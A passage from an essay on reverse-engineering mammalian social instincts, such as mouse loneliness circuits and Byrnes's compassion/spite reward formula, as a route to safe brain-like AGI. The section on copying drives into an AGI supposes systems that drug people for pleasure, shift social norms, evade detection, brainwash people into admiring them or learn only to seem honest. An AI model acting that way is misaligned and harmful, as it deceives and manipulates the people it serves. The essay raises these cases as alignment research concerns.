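$$n_{t+1} = n_t + \alpha\,(1-n_t)(1-s_t) - \beta\,n_t\,s_t$$

$$\text{reward}_t = n_t\,[\,b\,s_t - a\,(1-s_t)\,]$$

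While the mouse is alone, its need rises towards 1 at a rate that depends on α, and the mouse gets a negative reward in proportion to that need. During contact, the need falls at a rate that depends on β, and the reward is positive. With one-minute steps, an α of 0.0005 and a β of 0.05, the need rises from 0 to 0.97 over five days alone, then falls below 0.05 after an hour together. This roughly matches how the mice behaved.

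The formula also shows what the experiments have not established. In it, contact becomes less rewarding as the need falls. Something like this has to happen, or mice would never stop huddling, but the reunion neurons were about equally active however much contact the mice sought. If the reward does fade, the cause is probably elsewhere in the circuit, and nobody has measured it. The constants $a$ and $b$, which determine how much hunger or danger a mouse would put up with for company, are also unknown because the experiments did not measure such trade-offs.

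We also don't know where the brain stores $n$. When the researchers stimulated isolation neurons before a reunion and then turned off the light, mice still sought more contact, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. Some part of the brain must therefore keep track of $n$ after the artificial firing stops. Liu and colleagues suggest that slow-acting chemical messengers or changes in synaptic strength do this.

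The input is probably also more complicated than touch. The neurons responded differently to a sister than to an unfamiliar female, which touch alone doesn't explain unless mice touch strangers less. C57 mice didn't prefer the soft tunnel, so touch may matter less to them.

The rule may also apply only to adult females. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* that the effect of isolation depends on sex and context. Different cells are involved in young mice. Science Connected Magazine's *New Evidence Links Hunger Neurons to Social Needs in Early Life* reports that hypothalamic neurons best known for causing hunger became more active when young mice spent a few hours alone, and less active when the mice rejoined their siblings or peers. This drop depended on smell, and adult mice did not show the response.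 A programmer who wants a machine to develop these drives as it grows up may need one rule for childhood and another for adulthood.

Even a complete version of the rule would not make an AGI kind to people. The circuit makes the mouse want contact whether or not its companion benefits. An AGI with only this drive would want people around even if they wanted to leave.

### Parenting and aggression

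Some other circuits make a mouse treat its companions better or worse. Before Dulac's laboratory found the isolation neurons, it had found neurons in the same region, the preoptic area, that promote care for the young. When the researchers killed these neurons, mice became worse parents. When they used light to activate the neurons in males that would normally attack pups, the males groomed the pups instead. This is closer to kindness than the need for company is, because the pup benefits. But grooming is a fixed action, and the experiment doesn't show whether the male cares how the pup is doing.

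David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech studied aggression in the ventromedial hypothalamus. Stimulating neurons there made male mice attack females and even an inflated glove, so these cells can trigger an attack even without a suitable target. Later work found that weak stimulation of a similar group of cells could make males mount other mice, while stronger stimulation made them attack. A programmer would therefore need to know how strongly each group of cells fires in different situations, as well as what it connects to. According to Asterisk, Anderson's group has also identified a mating circuit that combines the animal's internal state with social contact, the same general form as the rule for company.

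These circuits also change during an animal's life. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance can alter the relative strength of innate drives. They compare this to updating a variable in a program, rather than to the cortex's open-ended learning. Anyone who copies a circuit from an adult still needs to find out which settings came from the genome and which from the animal's history.

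### Newborns and faces

Researchers cannot use light-sensitive proteins to control neurons in babies, so what they know about inborn social reactions in people comes mostly from behaviour. In 1991, the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson argued that newborns have an innate mechanism that turns their gaze towards anything matching a crude template of a face, such as two dark patches above a third. They thought the mechanism was mostly below the cortex and kept faces in view until the cortex had learned to recognize them. They cited experiments in which newborns followed a face-like drawing further with their eyes than one with the same features scrambled.

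Later studies have made the mechanism seem less specific to faces. Newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half than the lower half, even if the patterns look nothing like a face. The genome might therefore specify a general visual bias that happens to favor faces in a baby's normal surroundings. EEG recordings from newborns have also found responses to face-like patterns that seem to come from the cortex, so the brainstem may not produce the preference by itself.

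The input and output are fairly clear here, but researchers disagree about the location. A programmer could still copy the rule by making a camera turn towards face-like shapes. Attention to faces leads a machine to learn about people, but it doesn't make the machine care about them.

### Whether the human circuits match

Mouse circuits are useful for copying human drives only if humans have the same circuits. Tadross and colleagues tested part of this by comparing gene activity in neurons from the human and mouse hypothalamus. They combined tissue from eight people who had died with published data from three more, for a total of 433,369 human cells, slightly more than the 384,925 in *HypoMap*, an atlas of the mouse hypothalamus. They found no mouse counterpart for 131 of the 413 human neuron types (32%) and no human counterpart for 70 of the 320 mouse types (22%).

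Some of this mismatch arose because the two atlases do not cover exactly the same tissue. But both atlases sample one large group of neurons from the middle of the hypothalamus well, and 30 of the 91 human types in that group still had no mouse counterpart. If drives depend on cell types as closely as Chen and Macosko think, people could have drives that no experiment on mice would reveal.

Even matching human and mouse cells can differ in what they respond to. In people, one type of appetite-suppressing neuron has receptors for leptin, a hormone from body fat, and GLP-1, the hormone that drugs such as semaglutide imitate. In mice, these receptors are on two separate groups of neurons. Liu and colleagues used the gene *Mc4r*, among others, to identify the isolation neurons. Tadross and colleagues found a human type, probably in the medial preoptic area, that uses this gene heavily, but the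 matching mouse cells do not use it. Someone who searched for human isolation neurons by that gene alone could pick the wrong cells.

The atlas draws on only eleven donors, too few to compare men with women, and this kind of data identifies the genes a cell uses more reliably than the genes it doesn't use. Tadross and colleagues mostly studied appetite. No one can tell from gene activity alone whether a cell causes loneliness.

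To find that out, someone would have to record from the cells or control them. Ordinary brain scanners average over many thousands of neurons, so they couldn't distinguish two intermingled groups like the isolation and reunion neurons. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to treat illness, and Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt despair or shame when an electrode stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. This is some of the best evidence that these regions take part in complicated human emotions. But such cases are rare, and the current affects every type of cell near the electrode and any passing fibres.

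Genetics provides natural experiments on far more people. Tadross and colleagues analysed gene sequences from 419,692 people and found that rare damaging variants in six of 426 candidate genes were associated with body weight. Researchers could look for similar links between hypothalamic cells and social behaviour, although generosity is harder to measure than weight. This method may not rule out many cell types, since a separate analysis of common variants found a significant link to weight for 291 of the 452 hypothalamic cell types.

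### Maps of the wiring

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a piece of tissue and every synapse between them. In September 2026, an international team published one for the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives its size as 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to collect the images, and the project took about ten years.

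About 95% of the fly's brain cells are common to both sexes, and the rest could help explain why males court and females lay eggs. *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a path from the eye, through a male-only type of neuron involved in courtship, to a neuron that controls movement. It also describes types of neuron that occur in both sexes but connect to different neurons in each. Because the two brains are so alike, their few differences are good places to look for the causes of different behaviour.

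Maps of mammal brains are still far from this stage. The most detailed one covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the whole brain. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that more than 150 scientists spent over seven years on it. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, the map contains 523 million synapses, and the researchers recorded the neurons' activity as the mouse watched videos, then sliced up the tissue.

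NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) describes a Harvard project to map ten cubic millimetres of brain tissue, mostly in the hippocampus. The project will be a useful test of the technology. But the largest mapping efforts in mammals so far have focused on the hippocampus and the visual cortex, which belong to the Learning Subsystem and are the wrong regions for someone who wants to copy innate drives.

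Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, wants to change this. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered how to design networks and make them learn, but have paid much less attention to what the networks should learn from, which the Steering Subsystem handles in animals. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years to map five whole brains: those of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Marblestone and Payne hope that comparing these brains will reveal which circuits make animals sociable, and keep researchers from reading too much into any one species.

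The comparison between male and female mice could work as well as it did in flies. The other comparisons are harder to interpret, because a vole differs from a mole-rat in many ways unrelated to sociability. A vole species that does not form pairs would be a better comparison for the prairie vole. Marblestone himself suggests comparing related species with different social instincts in the Asterisk essay.

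The budget depends on technology that is still developing. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that people would need about 100,000 person-years to correct the errors software makes when it reconstructs a mouse brain. At an assumed 50,000 dollars per person-year, that would cost 5 billion dollars. Marblestone and Payne estimate that conventional correction would take only hundreds of person-years, and expect a whole map to cost nearer 30 million dollars with new methods. E11 Bio, a non-profit that Payne leads, labels neurons with combinations of proteins so that software can automatically check which pieces belong to the same cell. E11 Bio (2024) expects this method to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would reduce 5 billion dollars to 50 million.

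These forecasts come from people who are building the technology and would benefit from the funding. Marblestone and Payne also have an ambitious schedule. They plan to map ten cubic millimetres in a first-year pilot and a complete mouse brain, 50 times larger, by the end of the second year. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) is somewhat more cautious and concludes that mapping a mouse brain might be possible in the near future, but that mapping a human brain is a more distant goal.

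A finished wiring map would still not provide a reward function. Wellcome recommends also measuring neuronal activity or molecular labels in smaller pieces of mouse brain, because the wiring is much more useful when combined with them. In Dulac's circuit, a perfect wiring diagram would have shown that reunion neurons connect to isolation neurons. Labels for the chemicals they release would have added that most of these connections are inhibitory. But the diagram would not have shown that the isolation neurons fire when the mouse is alone, that this feels bad, or that the feeling takes days to build up and an hour to fade.

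A wiring map would be most useful for choosing experiments. Marblestone writes that testing Byrnes's more detailed hypotheses without a unified map would be "something of a fishing expedition". With a map, a researcher who had found one cell type involved in a drive could look up everything connected to it and go directly to testing the likely candidates. Marblestone expects this work to take more than a few years to produce useful results, and he warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

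### Guilt and fairness

Researchers have made the most progress on drives that a mouse can express by approaching or avoiding something. An observer can count how often a mouse seeks company, attacks a rival or picks up a pup. Guilt is harder to study because it depends on thinking that one has wronged somebody. If a mouse behaved differently after hurting a companion, researchers would have to rule out fear of retaliation and distress at the companion's squeals. Fairness requires comparing what one got with what others got, but a mouse that refuses a small reward may only have expected a bigger one.

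Patrick Mineault raises a broader version of this problem in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* He favours copying only the brain computations that would make AI safer, but admits that neuroscientists poorly understand many of the most relevant ones, including how the brain balances competing rewards and how people model other minds to cooperate.

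Guilt might still be simple at the level of the hypothalamus. The same unpleasant signal could serve for many kinds of social trouble, with the cortex distinguishing a broken promise from isolation. The patients who felt shame during electrical stimulation had done nothing shameful to cause it, which is consistent with this idea. But those cases show only that stimulation can produce the feeling. No experiment on mice has identified what activates the same cells when a person remembers letting down a friend.

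## From brain circuits to a reward function in code

Suppose Jun tells Ana that Xiu admires her, and Ana feels a rush of pleasure. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the reward came from her Steering Subsystem, but her concepts of admiration and of Xiu are in her cortex, stored as unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". If Jun had named Fang instead, Ana might have felt nothing, although her cortex would have been processing much the same kinds of data. Some areas of the cortex reliably process sounds and others images, so genetically specified wiring can make use of that difference, but it doesn't distinguish a thought about Xiu from one about Fang. To solve the symbol grounding problem, Byrnes has to explain how Ana's thought triggers the right hardwired reaction.

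Byrnes had been stuck on this problem since 2019. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposed a solution. He wanted an explanation that a programmer could turn into code and that was consistent with everyday behaviour, evolution and what is known about the brain. The proposal starts with innate detectors, adds learning, and ends with a circuit that produces rewards, though he is less confident about the later parts.

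### Detectors and predictors

The detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Byrnes proposes that they all switch on one signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) He is confident that such detectors exist, because nearly all animals have innate behaviours directed only at their own species. Newborns' preference for face-like patterns is also consistent with them, if that preference comes from the brainstem.

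Nobody has found the flag. Byrnes guesses that it is in the medial preoptic area, where Liu and colleagues found neurons for loneliness in mice. He suggests looking for it by locating a face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each destination.

Detectors alone cannot explain Ana's pleasure, because Xiu wasn't there to be detected. Byrnes therefore adds predictors, small groups of neurons that learn to anticipate a hardwired reaction from whatever the cortex is doing. In its simplest form, a predictor follows this rule:

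$$o = w \cdot x \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(s - o)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the pattern of activity in the cortex, $w$ is the learned connection strengths, and $o$ is the predictor's output. The Steering Subsystem supplies $s$, which is 1 when the reaction occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much each error changes the connections.

If spiders frighten Ana, her predictor learns to respond to any pattern that tends to accompany the fright, including cobwebs and a certain corner of the basement. Its output alone can then trigger the fear, so she shudders when someone says there is a spider behind her. The thought of an absent person can switch on the flag in the same way. The patterns don't need labels, because the predictor learns which ones matter from the timing of the reactions.

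Byrnes is as sure of the predictors as of the detectors. A preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), draws on research into this kind of learning in the amygdala. That research supports the general mechanism but doesn't establish that the brain has a predictor for this particular flag.

A predictor that learned all the time would learn some false associations. If a spider appeared while Ana was daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the rule would connect fear with Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the Steering Subsystem prevents this by forcing Ana's attention onto the spider, so that $x$ represents the spider when learning happens. It also sets α to zero when learning would mislead the predictor. He suspects that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, is involved in both, but he doesn't know the details.

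### Reading another person's feelings

The Steering Subsystem also needs information about how the other person feels. Suppose Ana has a tyrannical boss, Zoe. Byrnes proposes that Ana has two predictors for arousal, the bodily state of being keyed up, with different inputs. One receives what Ana sees. Because meetings with Zoe are stressful, it learns to put Ana on alert whenever Zoe approaches. The other receives the cortex's representation of how Ana's body feels. It learns the seemingly trivial rule that when the cortex represents a keyed-up feeling, Ana's body is keyed up.

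The second predictor becomes useful when Ana notices Zoe. The flag switches on and, for a fraction of a second, cuts off Ana's attention to her own body. The part of her cortex that represents feelings no longer has to match her body, so it settles on whatever fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Zoe. If Zoe looks tense, it represents tension. The predictor then gives the output it would give for Ana's own tension, and because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat this as Zoe's feeling. Meanwhile, α is zero, because otherwise the predictor would learn from Ana's own calm to ignore the pattern.

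If this is right, innate social drives can respond directly only to what other people feel, not to what they see or think. The Steering Subsystem has signals for pain, warmth and arousal but none for saxophones, so it could not use the information that Zoe is looking at one.

Byrnes feels "pretty good" about this mechanism, but nobody has observed it. People often fail to notice large changes in front of them, so they could easily miss a short gap in attention to the body. That makes the proposal possible, but it also means people can't check it by examining their own experience.

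### From feelings to rewards

Byrnes calls the last part the "compassion / spite circuit". He describes it with diagrams, and its core amounts to a short formula:

$$\text{reward} = c \times a \times f \times p$$

- $c$ is the flag, 1 when Ana is thinking of a person and 0 otherwise.
- $a$ is her arousal on noticing the person, from 0 to 1, which reflects how much seems to be at stake.
- $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend.
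- $p$ runs from −1 to 1 and is how pleased or displeased the person seems.

Suppose a friendly manager, with an $f$ of 0.5, seems fairly pleased, with a $p$ of 0.6. If dealing with the manager raises Ana's arousal to 0.8, she gets a reward of 0.24. An equally friendly and equally pleased neighbour, who raises it only to 0.2, gives her 0.06. If Ana came to see the manager as an enemy, with an $f$ of −0.5, the manager's pleasure would give her a reward of −0.24 and the manager's misery would give her a positive reward, so the same circuit produces both compassion and spite.

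It also produces a wish to be liked, without any extra parts. Ana's arousal tends to be high when someone makes eye contact with her, turns to face her or calls her name, and at those moments the other person is almost always thinking about her. So the largest rewards come when people are pleased while thinking about Ana, and she learns to want that. Jun's news activates the patterns she has learned for such moments. Her predictors switch on the circuit and she gets a reward, even though Xiu is absent and no hardwired part of her brain represents admiration.

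Byrnes describes this part of the proposal as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them. Both results fit the circuit, but Byrnes notes that they also fit a simpler rule, such as a reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. The full circuit would also lead one to expect rats to go out of their way to harm rats they hate, but he found no evidence either way.

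Byrnes also leaves most of the calculation of the value $f$ for later work, though he thinks it depends partly on whether good things happen when the person is around. He expects two groups of neurons, one for friend and one for enemy, that inhibit each other as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), he says that to his knowledge nobody has found them.

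He has already changed parts of the theory. He used to think that people most want admiration from those they admire, but now thinks that this desire depends on how much seems to be at stake. One of his examples is a nine-year-old who craved his parents' admiration but didn't care that a four-year-old idolized him. In June 2026 he added a note to his earlier post *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading the post.

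### Sympathy and approval in everyday life

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| How you see the other person | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

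Sympathy Reward makes people help their friends, and Byrnes thinks it is a large part of why a principle such as "prevent suffering" seems right to them. It can also make them ignore suffering. If a friend's pain is unpleasant to Ana, she can end that feeling by relieving the pain or by thinking about something else. She can also persuade herself that her friend is fine, or unimportant, or an enemy who deserves it, or she can stop seeing the friend as a person. Byrnes compares this choice to finding litter in a park, where a visitor may pick up one piece but will go elsewhere if somebody has emptied a dumpster on the grass.

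Approval Reward is meant to explain why people follow norms, seek status, claim credit and avoid blame. It also gives Ana a reason not to look away from someone's suffering, since she enjoys imagining that others see her as compassionate. Byrnes uses it to explain why people who relieve someone's suffering often feel better than they did before they knew about it. Sympathy alone would only remove their discomfort.

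Byrnes also traces pride to Approval Reward. Because the predictors respond to imagined people as well as real ones, someone can care how a cartoon hero would judge her, or stand up for a principle when she expects everyone around her to scorn her. He therefore rejects the view that people are secretly pursuing status whenever they act on principle. He thinks status is too abstract for the genome to specify as a goal, and that status-seeking and pride both develop from the same simpler drive.

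A reader of Social drives 2 objected that approval can't explain how people began to punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that people at first get angry for ordinary reasons. If Beth argues for sushi when Alice wants pizza, she threatens Alice's evening, and Alice starts to treat her as an enemy. Everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry about things they dislike. Carol can then show Doris that she shares Doris's values by getting angry at someone who violates them. The reader found this plausible, provided Byrnes could explain how $f$ changes.

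Another reader, commenting on *Social drives 1*, asked why people feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting to defeat his army. Byrnes has suggested, in a different exchange, that someone can seem like a friend one moment and an enemy the next, depending on what one notices about him. That could explain the reaction to the soldier. But if $f$ can change sign within a second, almost any behaviour will fit the formula until someone can measure $f$ independently.

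### Empathy as a by-product of learning

Some researchers doubt that empathy needs a special circuit. Beren Millidge argued in a 2023 post, quoted in Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default*, that empathy is "a natural consequence of learnt reward models". On his account, a brain has to learn which situations will be good or bad for it. Seeing someone else burn a hand resembles burning one's own, so the prediction of pain carries over. If so, evolution did not need to select for empathy because of its social benefits, and a brain-like AGI might acquire some empathy without anyone writing it into the reward function.

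Byrnes grants that this is partly true but thinks the brain would soon correct the error, since watching someone else get burned does not burn the watcher. Suppose the sight at first produces half the response that a real burn would, and each occasion corrects a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 occasions, the response is less than a twentieth as strong as the response to a real burn. The circuit he proposes avoids this because the relevant predictor stops learning while a person is thinking about someone else, and because the circuit delivers a real reward or punishment, which later learning confirms.

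The disagreement depends on whether a brain can tell the two situations apart. If it couldn't, every real burn would restore the response. Byrnes thinks it easily can, just as someone can love feta and dislike tofu even though they have things in common. An AGI that drew finer distinctions than people do would lose this kind of empathy even faster. High-functioning sociopaths are also hard to explain on Millidge's account because they learn well in other respects, though their learning could differ in some unidentified way.

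Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* reports that most scientists divide empathy into three parts: sharing another's feeling, understanding it, and wanting to do something about their suffering. It traces sharing feelings to parental care and group living, so on that view evolution selected for it. Millidge's mechanism would mainly explain sharing. A machine that shared someone's distress might avoid that person, so an AGI's designers would still need a drive that makes helping more rewarding than leaving.

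### Writing the circuit into an AGI

The reward formula would take one line of code, but its inputs would be much harder to supply. For $c$, existing software can recognise faces and speech, and a predictor could extend the response to people the AGI only thinks about.

For $p$, the AGI needs concepts that correspond to human emotions, and the reward function has to find them among everything else the AGI has learned. Byrnes doubts that programmers could write such concepts by hand, because most of what matters about an emotion like embarrassment is how it relates to countless situations, and the AGI has to learn those relations. He leans towards interpretability, the study of what the internal patterns of a trained network represent. He thinks any of the methods would benefit from a complete model of human emotions, which nobody has.

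In 2026, Byrnes set out what could go wrong if programmers copied Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into a powerful AGI. The first danger is that the AGI would sympathize with the wrong things. If its detectors missed people in some situations, it could be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. If the detectors responded too readily, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People make both mistakes. They have ignored the suffering of slaves, and Byrnes believes that Blake Lemoine sympathized too readily when he tried to help Google's language model LaMDA. Byrnes would tune an AGI to care only about people and rely on their wishes to protect animals, so animals would be protected only as much as people wanted.

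The second danger comes from sympathy that works as intended. An AGI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure would have reason to strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip, or to replace humanity with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. In people, Approval Reward discourages such plans, because most of us would be ashamed to drug a friend against her will. An AGI would need a balance between sympathy and Approval Reward, and nobody knows how strong each should be. The AGI might also reach the same outcome slowly, by shifting society's norms until people accepted the drip. Byrnes thinks that an AGI with foresight and pride in its conduct could notice this and refuse, but he doesn't guarantee that it would.

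A drive for approval has its own dangers. If people behave well mainly because they might get caught otherwise, an AGI too clever to be caught would have no reason to behave well. If it wanted real admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes argued both sides and concluded that pride in one's own virtues can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

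The plan depends partly on how the pride develops. A man might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or because he loves it himself and comes to admire others who do. An AGI that learned honesty in the first way, from the approval of one supervisor, would probably learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest and gets the same approval. Byrnes prefers the second way. He would give the AGI a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hope that these grow into pride in being truthful with others. He explains his own honesty this way and admits that this may bias him. He currently likes this plan better than any other he has considered, but he still expects it to fail.

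### Why not copy people exactly?

Byrnes advises against copying human drives as exactly as possible, though that might seem to avoid these problems, since people seldom drug their friends. Besides weakening jealousy, he would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, for instance by never letting $f$ fall below zero. But in his account, people learn to punish norm-breakers partly through the anger they feel towards enemies, so an AGI without this anger might follow norms itself but never defend them.

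An exact copy of the circuit would also not produce the same motives in an agent with different experiences. Ana's predictor can detect Zoe's tension because Ana has felt tense herself. A machine without a stomach would have no experience of nausea to help it recognise nausea in someone else, unless its designers supplied a substitute.

Upbringing matters for a similar reason. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts when she sees people at a distance or overhears them, but reacts strongly when someone looks at her or speaks to her. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she grows up caring more about approval than about other people's happiness. By the same reasoning, an AGI that met people only when they typed requests to it would also come to care more about approval, even if its programmers had copied the circuit carefully.

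Harsher examples come from children who grew up in neglectful orphanages or without human company, and people from different cultures have held very different views of slavery. Byrnes thinks a loving human family would probably suit an AGI that already had the right drives, but he doubts that raising one this way is necessary, practical or the best option.

An AGI may also think much faster than people. At 100 times human speed, it would do more than three minutes' worth of human thinking during a two-second smile, and 100 days' worth during a day without visitors. Some people deteriorate badly without social contact, and Byrnes is unsure whether that is a deep feature of social drives or a setting that programmers could change.

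It is also unknown how greater intelligence would affect the motives. Byrnes compares two brilliant people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was kind, and the physicist William Shockley, who in Byrnes's opinion was not kind at all. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people and wouldn't trust one to hold for a machine far outside the human range.

### The easy and the hard argument for safety

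In his introductory series, Byrnes distinguishes two ways to argue that an AGI with social instincts would be safe. The easy argument is that the AGI falls within the human range in every respect, so whatever we know about people applies to it. Its builders wouldn't need to understand why the drives work. But the human range includes both Shockley and Noether, so they would still have to choose which people the AGI should resemble.

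This argument fails if the AGI is outside the range in even one respect that matters, and it would almost certainly be outside in several. The copy of the drives will probably also be incomplete. Byrnes thinks we can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour, and we couldn't assume that leaving out the rest would be harmless.

That leaves the hard argument, which needs a theory of how particular drives and experiences combine to form motives. With such a theory, designers could predict the motives of an AGI with no body and unusual early experiences, then adjust its drives or experiences until those motives were acceptable. Byrnes describes the theory as a textbook that nobody has written. Tests in a closed environment and inspection of the AGI's internal patterns could provide further evidence, but he doubts they would be enough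 without the theory.

Byrnes's account of Phoebe is an early attempt at one page of that textbook. It implies that people with naturally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion than others do. Researchers could test this prediction, which Byrnes makes in a footnote and says he has not checked.

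## Why brain-like AGI safety researchers prefer reverse-engineering

Byrnes, a research fellow at the Astera Institute, ends his introductory series with eight research programmes and rates his enthusiasm for each out of five stars. He gives five stars to reverse-engineering human social instincts and to three other programmes.

| Research programme | Stars |
| --- | --- |
| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | 5 |
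| Make an AGI's concepts extend sensibly to unusual cases | 5 |
| Prove anything rigorous about the meaning of what an AGI has learned | 5 |
| Assemble a complete plan for safe AGI | 5 |
| Design reward functions | 4 (5 for work aimed at safety) |
| Check Byrnes's claims about neuroscience | 3 |
| Build a large, readable model of human knowledge | 3 |
| Build a secure environment for testing AGI | 3 |

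Byrnes's list of research projects does not include a search for drives. He rates reverse-engineering social instincts above checking his own neuroscience, even though he says people should throw out the rest of the series if the neuroscience is wrong.

He advises researchers to work on both social instincts and controlled AGI as routes to safe AGI, because nobody knows whether either will succeed. But if an AGI is to have social drives, he wants people to write them. In a forum discussion, he compared two plans. In one, programmers work out how to make a "caring drive" that would still work in a superintelligence, and put it in the code. In the other, they evolve agents in a social environment and hope that such a drive emerges. He prefers the first plan, with tests in a closed environment and comparisons with the human brain as checks.

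Byrnes reports a similar proposal by David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly, who would reverse-engineer human social instincts, install them in an AGI, and then raise it in a loving human family. Marblestone also aims to find the circuits behind social drives, by mapping animal brains. Two members of the forum where Byrnes publishes have started a list of human instincts and a simulation of how an agent learns from them.

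This is a small group, and Byrnes has influenced several of its members, so their agreement adds little to his arguments. He estimates that the world spends about $150 million a year on AGI safety and guesses that well under 1% of it, less than $1.5 million, goes to technical alignment work unrelated to language models. That amount also covers people who favour other approaches.

### A forecast and a recommendation

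Byrnes forecasts that people will write an AGI's learning algorithm themselves, and he recommends that its social drives come from code that people understand. The forecast could come true even if everyone ignored the recommendation. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he expected developers to write a learning algorithm like the neocortex's, mostly ignore the rest of the brain, and start with whatever reward function was easy. He has also written that people may still not understand social instincts when AGI arrives, in which case developers could not copy them.

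In the essay, Byrnes breaks the comparison with evolution into three claims: an automated search finds an algorithm, the search does most of the real design work, and the algorithm it finds can think and learn without further help from the search. He doubts that all three will be true of the first AGI, but he can imagine any two being true.

At that time, he had no idea whether a human-written or an evolved AGI would be easier to make safe. In his later introductory series, he came to favour the human-written one, because its programmers could decide exactly how the reward function works and watch it run. With an evolved AGI, programmers would be lucky even to find the part that stores its model of the world.

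### How engineers copy nature

Engineers who wanted to build a machine that flies by flapping its wings studied flying animals, learned about aerodynamics, and built and tested prototypes. They did not simulate generations of bodies and keep those that flew best. Byrnes expects engineers to approach intelligence the same way. His other examples include the Wright brothers, who borrowed ideas from soaring birds, and artificial photosynthesis. In artificial photosynthesis, he knows of automated searches only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular spot.

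However, some engineers use evolution. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for evolving enzymes in the laboratory by mutating genes and keeping the variants that worked best. This approach works well when engineers can't predict what a change will do but can easily test thousands of changes.

Dogs are a closer precedent for social drives. Over thousands of years, people bred dogs that got on well with them, without understanding the brain circuits involved. But breeders had several advantages over AGI developers. They began with animals that already had social drives, they could judge a young dog within a year or two, and they saw how each dog treated real people. A dog that behaved well only while its owner was watching could also do only limited harm, unlike an AGI that did the same.

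So the history of engineering supports Byrnes's forecast better than his recommendation. Engineers seem to study nature when they can and use selection when that fails. Which method they would use for compassion depends on how hard its brain circuits are to understand and how easily they can test substitutes.

### What automated design is good for

Byrnes argues that automated design works best for programs that take little computing power to run and are too complicated to write by hand. Image classifiers, which engineers already design with learning algorithms, meet both conditions. A computer can run a classifier thousands of times a second, and the classifier has to contain a great many details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms are less suited to automated design because they may take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few general principles, such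 as the principle that things seen before are likely to turn up again.

A reward function fits neither description:

| Program | Too complicated to write by hand? | Cheap to run? | Cheap to judge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, by comparing its answers with the right ones |
| Learning algorithm | Not according to Byrnes | No | No, someone has to run it and test what it learned |
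| Reward function | Disputed | Yes | No, an agent has to grow up with it first |

Byrnes thinks the circuits behind social instincts compute relatively simple functions, and his formula for compassion and spite fits on one line. If he is right, people can write the code themselves once they understand the circuits. Chen and Macosko's comparison of the hypothalamus to tax software suggests a long list of special cases instead, which would make automated design more attractive. But each test would still take a whole lifetime. The length of each test therefore matters much more to the case against searching for drives than to the case against searching for learning algorithms.

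Byrnes also argues that past searches contributed very little information. By his count, the search by So and colleagues in *The Evolved Transformer* (2019) yielded 385 bits, far less than the human-written code around it. *AutoML-Zero*, which relied on search more than any other paper he knows of, produced effectively 16 lines of code, which its authors could easily understand. A search by Co-Reyes and colleagues rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way of learning from predicted rewards. Byrnes is unimpressed because the researchers already knew this method worked and had made sure the search could find it. He estimates that the search supplied at most 104 bits.

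But a useful drive may not need many more bits than that. About 112 bits were enough for the reward network that got Wang and colleagues' selfish learners to cooperate.

### DeepMind's discovered learning rule

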